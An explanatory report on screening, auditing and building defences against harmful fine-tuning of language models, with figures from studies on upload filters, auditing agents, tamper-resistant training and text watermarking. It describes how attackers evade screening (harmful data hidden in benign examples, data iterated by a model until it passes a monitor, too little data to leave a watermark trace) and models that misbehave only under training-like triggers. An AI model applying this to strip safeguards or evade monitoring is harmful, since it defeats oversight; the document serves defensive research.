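Accidents are different because a developer who unknowingly trains on a permissive model's text won't look for a replacement if that text disappears. The harmful text in public datasets adds up across models, and Huang and colleagues found that the damage grows with the share of harmful examples. Better safeguards on any widely used generator should therefore help a little, even if others stay permissive. To prevent accidents, the most important generator to guard is the one that contributes the most harmful text to other models' training data, which may not be the one that refuses least.

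## Can screening catch the data before training?

Screening can catch openly harmful data, but it often misses datasets in which no single example looks harmful. In a 2025 test on datasets of that kind, an AI auditor caught 56% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless training jobs. Screening also requires a company to run the training, so someone who trains downloaded weights on their own hardware avoids it.

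### Where a company can check

A company that sells fine-tuning handles the whole job, so it can scan the dataset when the customer uploads it, control what the model learns during training, and test the finished model before the customer uses it. Scanning the upload takes little compute and can stop a bad job before it starts. Testing the finished model takes more compute, but it measures behaviour directly, so it can also reveal when harmless data has weakened the model's refusals.

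Microsoft's service scans training data as the customer imports it, and doesn't charge for a training job that fails because of harmful content. After training, the service simulates conversations with the model and measures how often the replies are harmful. The categories it lists are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, which don't obviously cover malicious code or fraud. OpenAI's *Safety checks* reports that the company also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

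None of these checks exists for downloaded weights. Whoever trains the model chooses the data, runs the job and decides whether to test the result. Scanning a public dataset before using it helps a careful developer avoid accidental contamination, but nobody can make an attacker scan their data.

### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since July 2, 2026, even existing customers can start a job only if they have used a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027, and will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including versions that customers have fine-tuned, on January 14. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer writes that only GPT-4.1 models were available for training on example answers. OpenAI's newest models were therefore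 never open to this kind of attack through the self-serve service.

Google and Anthropic have also sold fine-tuning, as *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes. Anthropic opened training of one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon in 2024. Microsoft's cloud also offers fine-tuning of some open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b. Screening data for these open-weight models protects little, because a customer whose data fails the check can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

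In January 2024, a policy brief from the research institute Stanford HAI argued that closed models with a fine-tuning service were much closer to open models in risk. By that reasoning, ending the service protects a closed model better than any filter could, but it also takes a useful product away from legitimate customers.

### Scoring examples one at a time

The usual upload check is a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. It gives each pair of request $x_i$ and answer $y_i$ a score $s$, and flags the pair if the score is above a threshold $t$:

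$$s(x_i, y_i) > t$$

The company then needs a rule for when to reject a whole dataset. Rejecting any dataset with even one flagged example is too strict. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, a harmless dataset of 1,000 examples has a 63% chance of containing at least one flag ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). Tolerating a few flags avoids rejecting so many harmless datasets, but it also lets a few harmful examples through, and a few can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

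Better classifiers would ease this trade-off, but they wouldn't fix a more basic weakness, which is that they score each example separately while the effect of training depends on all the examples together. Dong and colleagues' student models picked up malicious behavior from their teacher model through lists of numbers that were harmless by any reasonable standard. No threshold would have helped, because no single list contained anything to detect.

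Harmful text can also be harder to recognise when the text around it is useful. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that two filter models blocked much less harmful material when it was part of otherwise useful examples.

Example-by-example screening also blocks legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes a job that Microsoft's service rejected for violent content. The organisation needed those examples to train a classifier and already had permission to change its content filters. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reports that OpenAI rejected a file after its public moderation tool had passed almost every example. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common false alarms are. The second suggests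 that OpenAI's upload check was stricter than its public tool, which would make it harder for an attacker to test data in advance.

### Why most alarms would be false

Harmful datasets are probably rare among all the datasets that customers upload, and this limits what an alarm can tell a company. Suppose that one dataset in 1,000 is harmful, and that a screening system catches 95% of harmful datasets and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For 100,000 uploads, the results would be:

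| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged datasets are harmful, or about 9%. This share is the system's precision. If $p$ is the share of datasets that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

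Catching more of the harmful datasets barely improves precision, the share of alarms that are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a system that caught every harmful dataset would have a precision of only 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half the alarms were real.

A precision of 9% is a serious problem if the company automatically rejects flagged datasets, because it would turn away more than ten innocent customers for every attacker. It is much less of a problem if people review the alarms. Reviewing all 1,094 at half an hour each would take about 547 hours, or just under six hours for each harmful dataset found, which a large company could manage.

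A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 harmful datasets and ten harmless ones would fail both, for a precision of 90%. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, a harmless dataset for training a violence detector would probably fail an upload scan and worry a second reviewer for the same reason.

### Checking reasoning traces

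Reasoning traces are harder to screen than ordinary answers because they mix safe and unsafe text and often mention harmful subjects for innocent reasons. Kakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which established moderation tools had F1 scores as much as 20 points lower on traces. F1 combines the share of harmful items a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1, or 100 points.

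The HarmThoughts tests checked traces one sentence at a time. Detectors that read a model's internal activity scored roughly 0.70 to 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from the rest. Their scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.50 when they had to classify sentences into 16 kinds of behaviour, such as inventing a good motive for the user or suggesting ways to hide a crime. The best general-purpose language model scored 0.56 on this harder task. A Llama model with three billion parameters reached 0.64 after training on the HarmThoughts labels, so a small specialised detector can beat a much larger general one.

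The detectors struggled partly because they judged each sentence separately, much as upload filters judge each example separately. A sentence noting that something is illegal can be real caution if a refusal follows, or an empty disclaimer if instructions follow. Kakkar and colleagues expect detectors that use the rest of the trace to do substantially better.

For screening uploads, telling harmful sentences from harmless ones matters more than naming the behaviour. But the scores don't show how well a detector would work at a fine-tuning service, because every trace in the test set came from a collection already labelled harmful or partly harmful. The tests don't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag ordinary traces, such as ones about algebra, which is what a company most needs to know because most uploads would be harmless.

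### Filtering during the training run

An and colleagues' defence, published in June 2026, leaves the harmful text in the dataset and tries to stop the model from learning it. It uses two reference models, a normal safety-trained model and a copy whose safeguards the researchers removed by training it on harmful data. The two give similar probabilities to ordinary text, but the unsafe copy gives much higher probabilities to the words of a harmful answer.

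During fine-tuning, the method compares the two probabilities for each token and reduces the training update if the unsafe model finds the token much more likely. At the settings in the paper, the share of the normal update that remains works out at roughly:

$$w_t = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2p_t}{p_t + n_t}\right)$$

$p_t$ is the safe model's probability for token $t$, and $n_t$ is the unsafe model's. If both models give a token a probability of 30%, $w_t$ is 1 and the target learns it normally. If the safe model gives it 2% and the unsafe model 60%, $w_t$ is about 0.06 and the target learns almost nothing from it. The reductions were mostly in the first few tokens of harmful answers, where Qi and colleagues had found most of the effect of safety training.

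The table shows attack success rates after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the defence. The harmful examples were either on their own or hidden in harmless data of two kinds:

| Target | Harmful data alone | Hidden in mathematics data | Hidden in dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% → 2.1% | 42.2% → 1.3% | 77.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.1% → 1.8% | 81.2% → 33.3% | 83.3% → 40.9% |
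| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% → 3.9% | 91.5% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

The defence worked very well on plain harmful data from this source. It was somewhat weaker on harmful examples from BeaverTails, where attacks still succeeded 9% to 17% of the time. Results against hidden harm ranged from excellent to poor. In the worst case, Gemma still complied with three-quarters of harmful requests, although the other defences in the comparison did worse. The defence had little effect on legitimate customers, since scores on the intended task fell by at most about four points and sometimes rose.

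The unsafe reference model is the weak point. If a dataset contains a type of harm that this model never learned, the two sets of probabilities will be similar and the target model will learn the harmful text normally. A company would therefore have to keep retraining its unsafe model on new kinds of harmful data.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) instead adds safe examples to the customer's data. It selects examples that a misaligned model predicts much less accurately than an aligned one does. A model that drifts towards bad behaviour will then predict these examples poorly, and training on them should push it back towards aligned behaviour.

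### Auditing the finished model

Egler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training, as an agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs. The agent reads examples from the dataset, forms a theory about what they teach, questions the model before and after training, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers gave the auditing agent models from eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, all trained through OpenAI's service. They chose attacks in which every example passed moderation. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total.

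| Tools | Attacks caught with no false alarms | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Reading the dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Reading the dataset and questioning both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the dataset | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including dataset summaries and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

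The standard test did badly because many of these models misbehaved only when a request resembled their training data and otherwise refused as usual. The agent did much better when it could read the dataset, work out what to look for, and adapt the test. This is a strong argument for checking the dataset and the finished model together, since checking each separately would have missed what the combined check found.

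The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate allows one false alarm, and allowing it raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. The results were more stable at a 5% false alarm rate, where the agent caught 60.1% of attacks with all its tools and three simpler sets of tools came within three points of that. Five harmless datasets also can't represent everything that customers upload. With 56.2% detection and 1% false alarms, if one job in 1,000 were an attack, only about 5% of alarms would be real.

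Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless dataset was in Kashmiri, and the model trained on it occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Flagging it is a success if the audit is meant to find models with weakened safeguards, but a mistake if it is meant to find attackers. A company needs to decide which it wants, because it may be right to withhold the model but wrong to punish the customer.

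A single audit, in which an agent read the dataset and questioned the models, caught 5.6% of attacks. When a senior agent reviewed ten separate audits of this kind before giving its own score, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms. Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, which was current in mid-2025.

Other studies confirm that passing standard tests is weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of standard test questions, but with a coding instruction that resembled the original training data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. An and colleagues produced a larger gap in a Llama model, which complied with 1.8% of harmful requests in ordinary tests and 85.5%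 in the setting it had been trained to respond to.

Companies can look inside their own models, which an agent that only asks questions can't do. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that one internal feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of their answers revealed a problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method from April 2026 that trains a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning. The same team has released 56 models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing methods.

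### Data that passes and still does damage

The strongest evidence against relying on upload screening comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data and practise against a monitor similar to those the company uses. After enough attempts, the data passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

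The test was designed to favour the attacker. A customer wouldn't normally have a copy of the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment also measured general misalignment, so it doesn't show how easily data that removes refusals would pass screening. But a model carried out the attack, and if failed attempts use only computing time, a filter that stops 99% of them may not keep out for long someone who can practise in private.

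Screening can also fail even when nobody has practised evading it, because the effect of an example may depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. Each request included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists without that name to the training data, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

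Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the first dataset, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't learn which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. The clean examples show the task without any hint of German, which leaves only the name to link with German.

The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The model was trained on examples of cheating at tasks, with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the figure was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the figure stayed at about 4.5%, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

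These experiments used small models and didn't test refusals. Clean data often weakens contamination, and Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on number lists in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples almost eliminated the effect. But their own result means that a developer who combines data from several sources can't test each source separately and assume the mixture is safe. The final dataset and the model trained on it both need to be checked.

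### Does imperfect screening still help?

Even a filter that attackers can beat may be worth having, because it makes the attack harder and leaves evidence. An uncensored model can produce openly harmful answers cheaply, as the attack on GPT-4 showed. To pass good screening, an attacker would need data that looks harmless, which takes more skill and more attempts. Each attempt uses an account and a means of payment, and gives the company a copy of the dataset. OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations.

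The evidence may be more useful after an attack than before it. A company that screens every upload has to find one harmful dataset among a thousand. If it later discovers that a customer's model is giving dangerous instructions, it knows which dataset to examine, so the low precision of the original alarm no longer matters. It can also look for similar uploads from other accounts.

This argument is weaker against organised attackers. Anthropic's reports of distillation describe tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so losing one account may do such a group little harm. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed that a model can do the trial and error. Anyone who finds screening too troublesome can switch to an open-weight model. Against such an attacker, screening can protect at most the closed model's extra ability, which is now a lead of some months.

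Screening is most useful against people who aren't trying to evade it. It easily catches amateurs who upload a well-known harmful dataset and businesses whose training data happens to contain a permissive model's answers. An upload scan won't detect accidental damage from harmless data, but a test of the finished model usually will, since nobody has trained the model to hide it. The test is therefore more important than the scan for ordinary customers, even though a determined attacker can plan for it.

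## Can a model be built to resist the data?

A developer can make a model harder to retrain for harm, but no published method reliably stops someone who has the weights, suitable data and some patience. Screening only works when a company runs the training, so protection for an open-weight model has to be built into its weights. The developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, so that the model has little of it to share even if it complies with every request, or modify the finished weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. Leaving knowledge out has worked better so far, although fine-tuning on a dataset that contains the missing knowledge can restore it.

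### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model ignorant of biology related to biological weapons by filtering its training text in two stages. A keyword search looked for terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject, and more than 90% of the training text passed without further checks. They could then use a small classifier to decide whether to keep each flagged document. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

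For most of pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the total. One version of the model used the classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, but no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected after pretraining withstood.

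But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, made them worse at using such passages. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also just read it, so the model adds less then.

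These were fairly weak models, and the researchers hadn't trained them as chatbots. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more filtering. They also conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusal. One attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Hacking is hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

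### Finer filters and active suppression

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

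The model trained with tokens removed still learned to refuse medical questions, despite its limited medical knowledge. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical text the filter had removed. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about one billion parameters, the results were:

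| Protection | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, and its advantage grew with model size. But Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even two million tokens is a small amount. The roughly 100,000 tokens that undid document filtering are only slightly more than the 87,743 in the dataset that removed GPT-4's refusals.

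*Deep Ignorance* measured something different, so its figure of 305 million tokens does not necessarily mean that its models were far more resistant. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them. When the attack ended, the suppressed model still scored lower on medical question sets than the model that had only been filtered.

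### When the dataset carries the missing knowledge

Filtering a model's training data probably wouldn't stop a few hundred compliant answers from removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. But to make a filtered model dangerous, an attacker also has to train it on the subject that was filtered out, which takes much more text. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used almost 3,500 times as many tokens as the GPT-4 dataset contained.

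It also takes a better generator, because a target that doesn't know the subject will learn the generator's mistakes, and test scores may not reveal them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping that training on the rewritten papers would make the real facts harder to learn, but the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology often rose. They suspect that the false papers made the models better at exploiting patterns in the multiple-choice questions. A higher score after training on a weak generator's answers would therefore be poor evidence that the target had learned anything usable.

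A model that knows the subject and complies with harmful requests could supply the material filtered out of another model's training data, but anyone who has such a model has little need for the filtered one. The more worrying source is a well-guarded expert model that answers harmless technical questions, as Claude did in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment. Their targets were ordinary open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the missing knowledge a filtered model would gain from such answers.

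Computing costs are a small obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They measured the cost in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from pretraining made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability, at a cost of between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has three billion parameters. Fine-tuning smaller models cost less, so the price could become an obstacle for much larger ones.

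Most of those viral sequences are public, so nobody needs a generator to write them. Good text about dangerous biology is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used, its companion datasets and the test questions together cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly hazardous material to be even harder to assemble. Filtering should therefore protect best where the knowledge is scarce, and very little where anyone can download it. A skilled generator would weaken that protection by making scarce knowledge easier to write down.

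Lacking knowledge also doesn't determine how quickly a model can learn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares versions of a model that give identical outputs but learn at different speeds. After 293 updates, one reached 58.5% accuracy on its new training data and another reached 69.3%. A developer who wants to claim that a filtered model resists retraining has to test it rather than rely on a list of what the filter removed.

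### Making harmful fine-tuning fail

Tamper-resistant training usually starts with a model that has dangerous knowledge and is meant to make its refusals survive retraining. Many methods simulate the attack during training. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original model so that the attacked version still tends to refuse. Vaccine and Booster also train against simulated attacks.

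Other methods make the attack backfire. SEAM, a "self-destructing" defence, compares two gradients, which are the directions in which a change to the parameters would most increase the model's error. One, $g_h$, is for harmful answers and the other, $g_b$, is for harmless text. SEAM trains the model to make this quantity as negative as possible:

$$\cos(g_h, g_b) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

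An attacker's training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the error on harmless text by about $-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$. If $g_h \cdot g_b$ is $-2$ and $\eta$ is 0.01, the error rises by about 0.02. Each step towards harmful answers therefore makes the model worse on harmless text, until it is no longer useful.

Some defences shape the weights so that harmful training progresses slowly. RepNoise and similar methods protect the internal patterns or parameters that safety depends on. Others change the safety examples, or how the model learns from them, without shaping the weights directly.

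Comparing these methods is difficult because each team chose its own attacks and tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of attack and searched for the most damaging settings of each. It excluded results in which a model lost more than a tenth of its general ability. Every model, including five with published defences, still reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

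The defences did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, it reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, though a Llama model's fell only to 0.41. These conditions are closer to accidental contamination than to a determined attack, so a careful developer might benefit from a defence that an attacker could easily defeat.

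### The May 2026 evaluation

The weights also have to resist attackers who don't train the model at all. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests, before and after the most successful of these attacks:

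| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% → 86% | 5% → 99% | 7% → 98% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 28% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 38% |

These rates are higher than a single attempt would achieve, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of an attack worked. Trying far fewer variants still produced most of the effect.

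TAR looks much stronger than SEAM here, but that may depend on the setup. In another of the paper's experiments, which used the same Llama model with BeaverTails requests, a simple attack succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. TAR also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM reduced it only to 63.0%.

That experiment included harmful fine-tuning, the attack these defences are designed to stop. It succeeded 77% of the time on the undefended model, 76% with RepNoise, 73% with SEAM, 72% with Booster, 57% with Vaccine and 50% with TAR. Kuo and colleagues proposed an extra stage of training against one of the simple attacks. Combined with TAR, it reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning to 43% and that of the simple attack to 67%. This was the best overall result in the comparison, though still a poor one.

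Kuo and colleagues argue that such defences fail because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Better engineering may not fix some of them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents theoretical limits on defences that try to slow harmful training, and recommends research on cryptography and changes to model design instead.

### Protecting a hosted model during training

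In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) protect a hosted model by temporarily removing its safeguards while it trains on a customer's data.

The company trains a small, removable set of extra parameters that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It keeps them attached while training a different set on the customer's data, then removes them before anyone uses the model. The method works because training changes a model most when it gives the target answer a low probability. If the model gives a harmful token a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the training loss. At 99%, it adds only 0.01. With the extra parameters attached, the model has almost nothing left to learn from harmful answers, but it can still learn the customer's task. Afterwards, the company merges in another set of parameters that strengthens refusals.

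The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples of school mathematics mixed with different shares of harmful data from BeaverTails. They measured how often the finished model gave harmful answers:

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers, undefended | Harmful answers, defended | Mathematics accuracy, undefended | Mathematics accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
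| 10% | 75.2% | 8.1% | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 8.8% | – | – |

The defence worked equally well whatever share of the data was harmful, and it also prevented the damage that harmless mathematics data did on its own. Some rival defences worked only when harmful examples were rare. With one that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, 19.6% of answers were harmful when 10% of the data was harmful, and 74.0% were harmful when all of it was. With 10% harmful data, Ham and colleagues' method also reduced harmful answers from 59.1% to 3.0% on a Gemma model and from 72.2% to 5.5% on a Qwen model.

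The method also adds little computing time. Preparing the extra parameters took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the company can reuse them for every customer. Training on a customer's data took no longer than usual.

Ham and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Their method also needs the temporary parameters to jailbreak the model thoroughly. When they trained those parameters on just 100 examples, the final model gave harmful answers 20.8% of the time. The method may also be weaker against kinds of harm that the temporary parameters never learned. It probably wouldn't stop a dataset from teaching unfamiliar dangerous facts, because a jailbroken model gives facts it hasn't learned just as low a probability as a guarded one does.

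### Open-weight releases and hosted services

For an open-weight release, filtering before or during pretraining is the better choice, because anyone who downloads the model can skip defences meant to run during fine-tuning but would still have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. Circuit breaking can add some protection against less determined attackers. For a hosted service, defences applied during and after the customer's training make more sense, because the company controls both stages and keeps the weights.

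Filtering can also help a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted customers. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight release, but in this setup it would let vetted scientists get help that other customers can't.

However, filtering has to happen before a model is finished, so it can't protect the capable open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An attacker can keep using those models until a filtered model is so much better that restoring its missing knowledge is worth the trouble.

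## Can provenance marks trace the data?

Provenance marks can trace training data to the model that wrote it, but only if that model's text carries a mark. The main technique is watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. An investigator can look for the pattern in a dataset or in a model trained on it. EU law has required companies to mark AI-generated text since August 2026, and Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the mark out.

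### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one partly at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and normally a random number decides between them. A watermarked model instead uses a number calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches.

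Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, build on a version of this called Gumbel-max. The key and the preceding tokens give each possible token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If $p_v$ is the model's own probability for that token, the model picks the token with the highest value of:

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.5 and a number of 0.3, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and a number of 0.8. "Overcast" scores $0.3^{2} = 0.09$ and "grey" scores $0.8^{2.5} = 0.57$, so the model writes "grey". An unlikely word such as "sugary", with a probability of 0.0001, would score almost zero even if its number were 0.99. The numbers change when the preceding words are different, and the model may then write "overcast".

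Averaged over all keys, each token is chosen exactly as often as it would be without the mark, so the mark shouldn't make the writing worse. Human judges compared 6,000 pairs of answers with and without the TextSeal mark. They preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no clear preference in the rest.

The arithmetic of detection is simplest for an older kind of watermark. There, the key divides the possible tokens at each position into "green" and "red", and the model leans slightly towards green. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and calculates:

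$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens checked, $G$ is the number that are green, and $\gamma$ is the share that would be green by chance. Unmarked text would therefore contain $\gamma T$ green tokens on average. The square root is the standard deviation, which is how far the count typically differs from that average by chance.

A slight preference for green tokens can be detected only in a long text. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a text of 10,000 tokens would have 5,000 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50$. If 5,200 are green, 200 more than expected, then $z = 200/50 = 4$. Only about one in 32,000 unmarked texts would score that high. With 1,000 tokens and the same 52% green, $z$ is only 1.3, which happens by chance about one time in ten.

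### Radioactivity

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark key favoured. Researchers call the text radioactive if this preference is detectable in the model. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) defines a dataset as radioactive if a statistical test on a model trained on it can reject, at a chosen significance level, the hypothesis that the dataset was not used in training.

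*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes such a test. The investigator feeds the marked text to the suspect model and records its most likely next token at each position. The formula stays the same, but $G$ now counts green predictions instead of green tokens in the text. A model can also predict a green token by copying a phrase from earlier in the passage, so the test needs some care. The mark must also act on individual tokens. Otherwise, a model that was never trained on the marked text but writes like the generator could predict too many green tokens and be wrongly flagged.

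Sander and colleagues tested whether their mark passes from one model to another. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters wrote watermarked solutions, with reasoning traces, to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong or repetitive solutions and trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on the remaining 2,352. They then checked its predictions for the mark at between 1.4 and 2.2 million positions. The probability of such a strong result by chance was $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$, so the mark had passed to the Qwen model. Training also raised that model's score on school mathematics from 64.5% to 79.9%, so its performance would have given a developer no reason to suspect the data.

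### How much data a trace needs

The TextSeal test scored 16 to 25 times as many tokens as the 87,743 in the dataset that removed GPT-4's refusals. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the number of tokens, it is possible to estimate what a smaller dataset would show. The TextSeal result corresponds to a $z$ of about 22. If a model picked up an equally strong preference from less data, the results would be roughly:

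| Data | Tokens | Estimated $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal test | 1.4 to 2.2 million | 22 |
| GPT-4 attack, full dataset | 87,743 | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| GPT-4 attack, a tenth of the data | about 8,800 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

On this estimate, the full GPT-4 dataset would leave a clear trace, but a tenth of it would not. That tenth was enough to make close to 100% of GPT-4's responses harmful. The estimate probably overstates how easy the data is to detect, because a model trained on less marked text should pick up a weaker preference as well as giving the test fewer tokens to score. Someone may therefore be able to remove a model's refusals with too little data to leave a clear trace.

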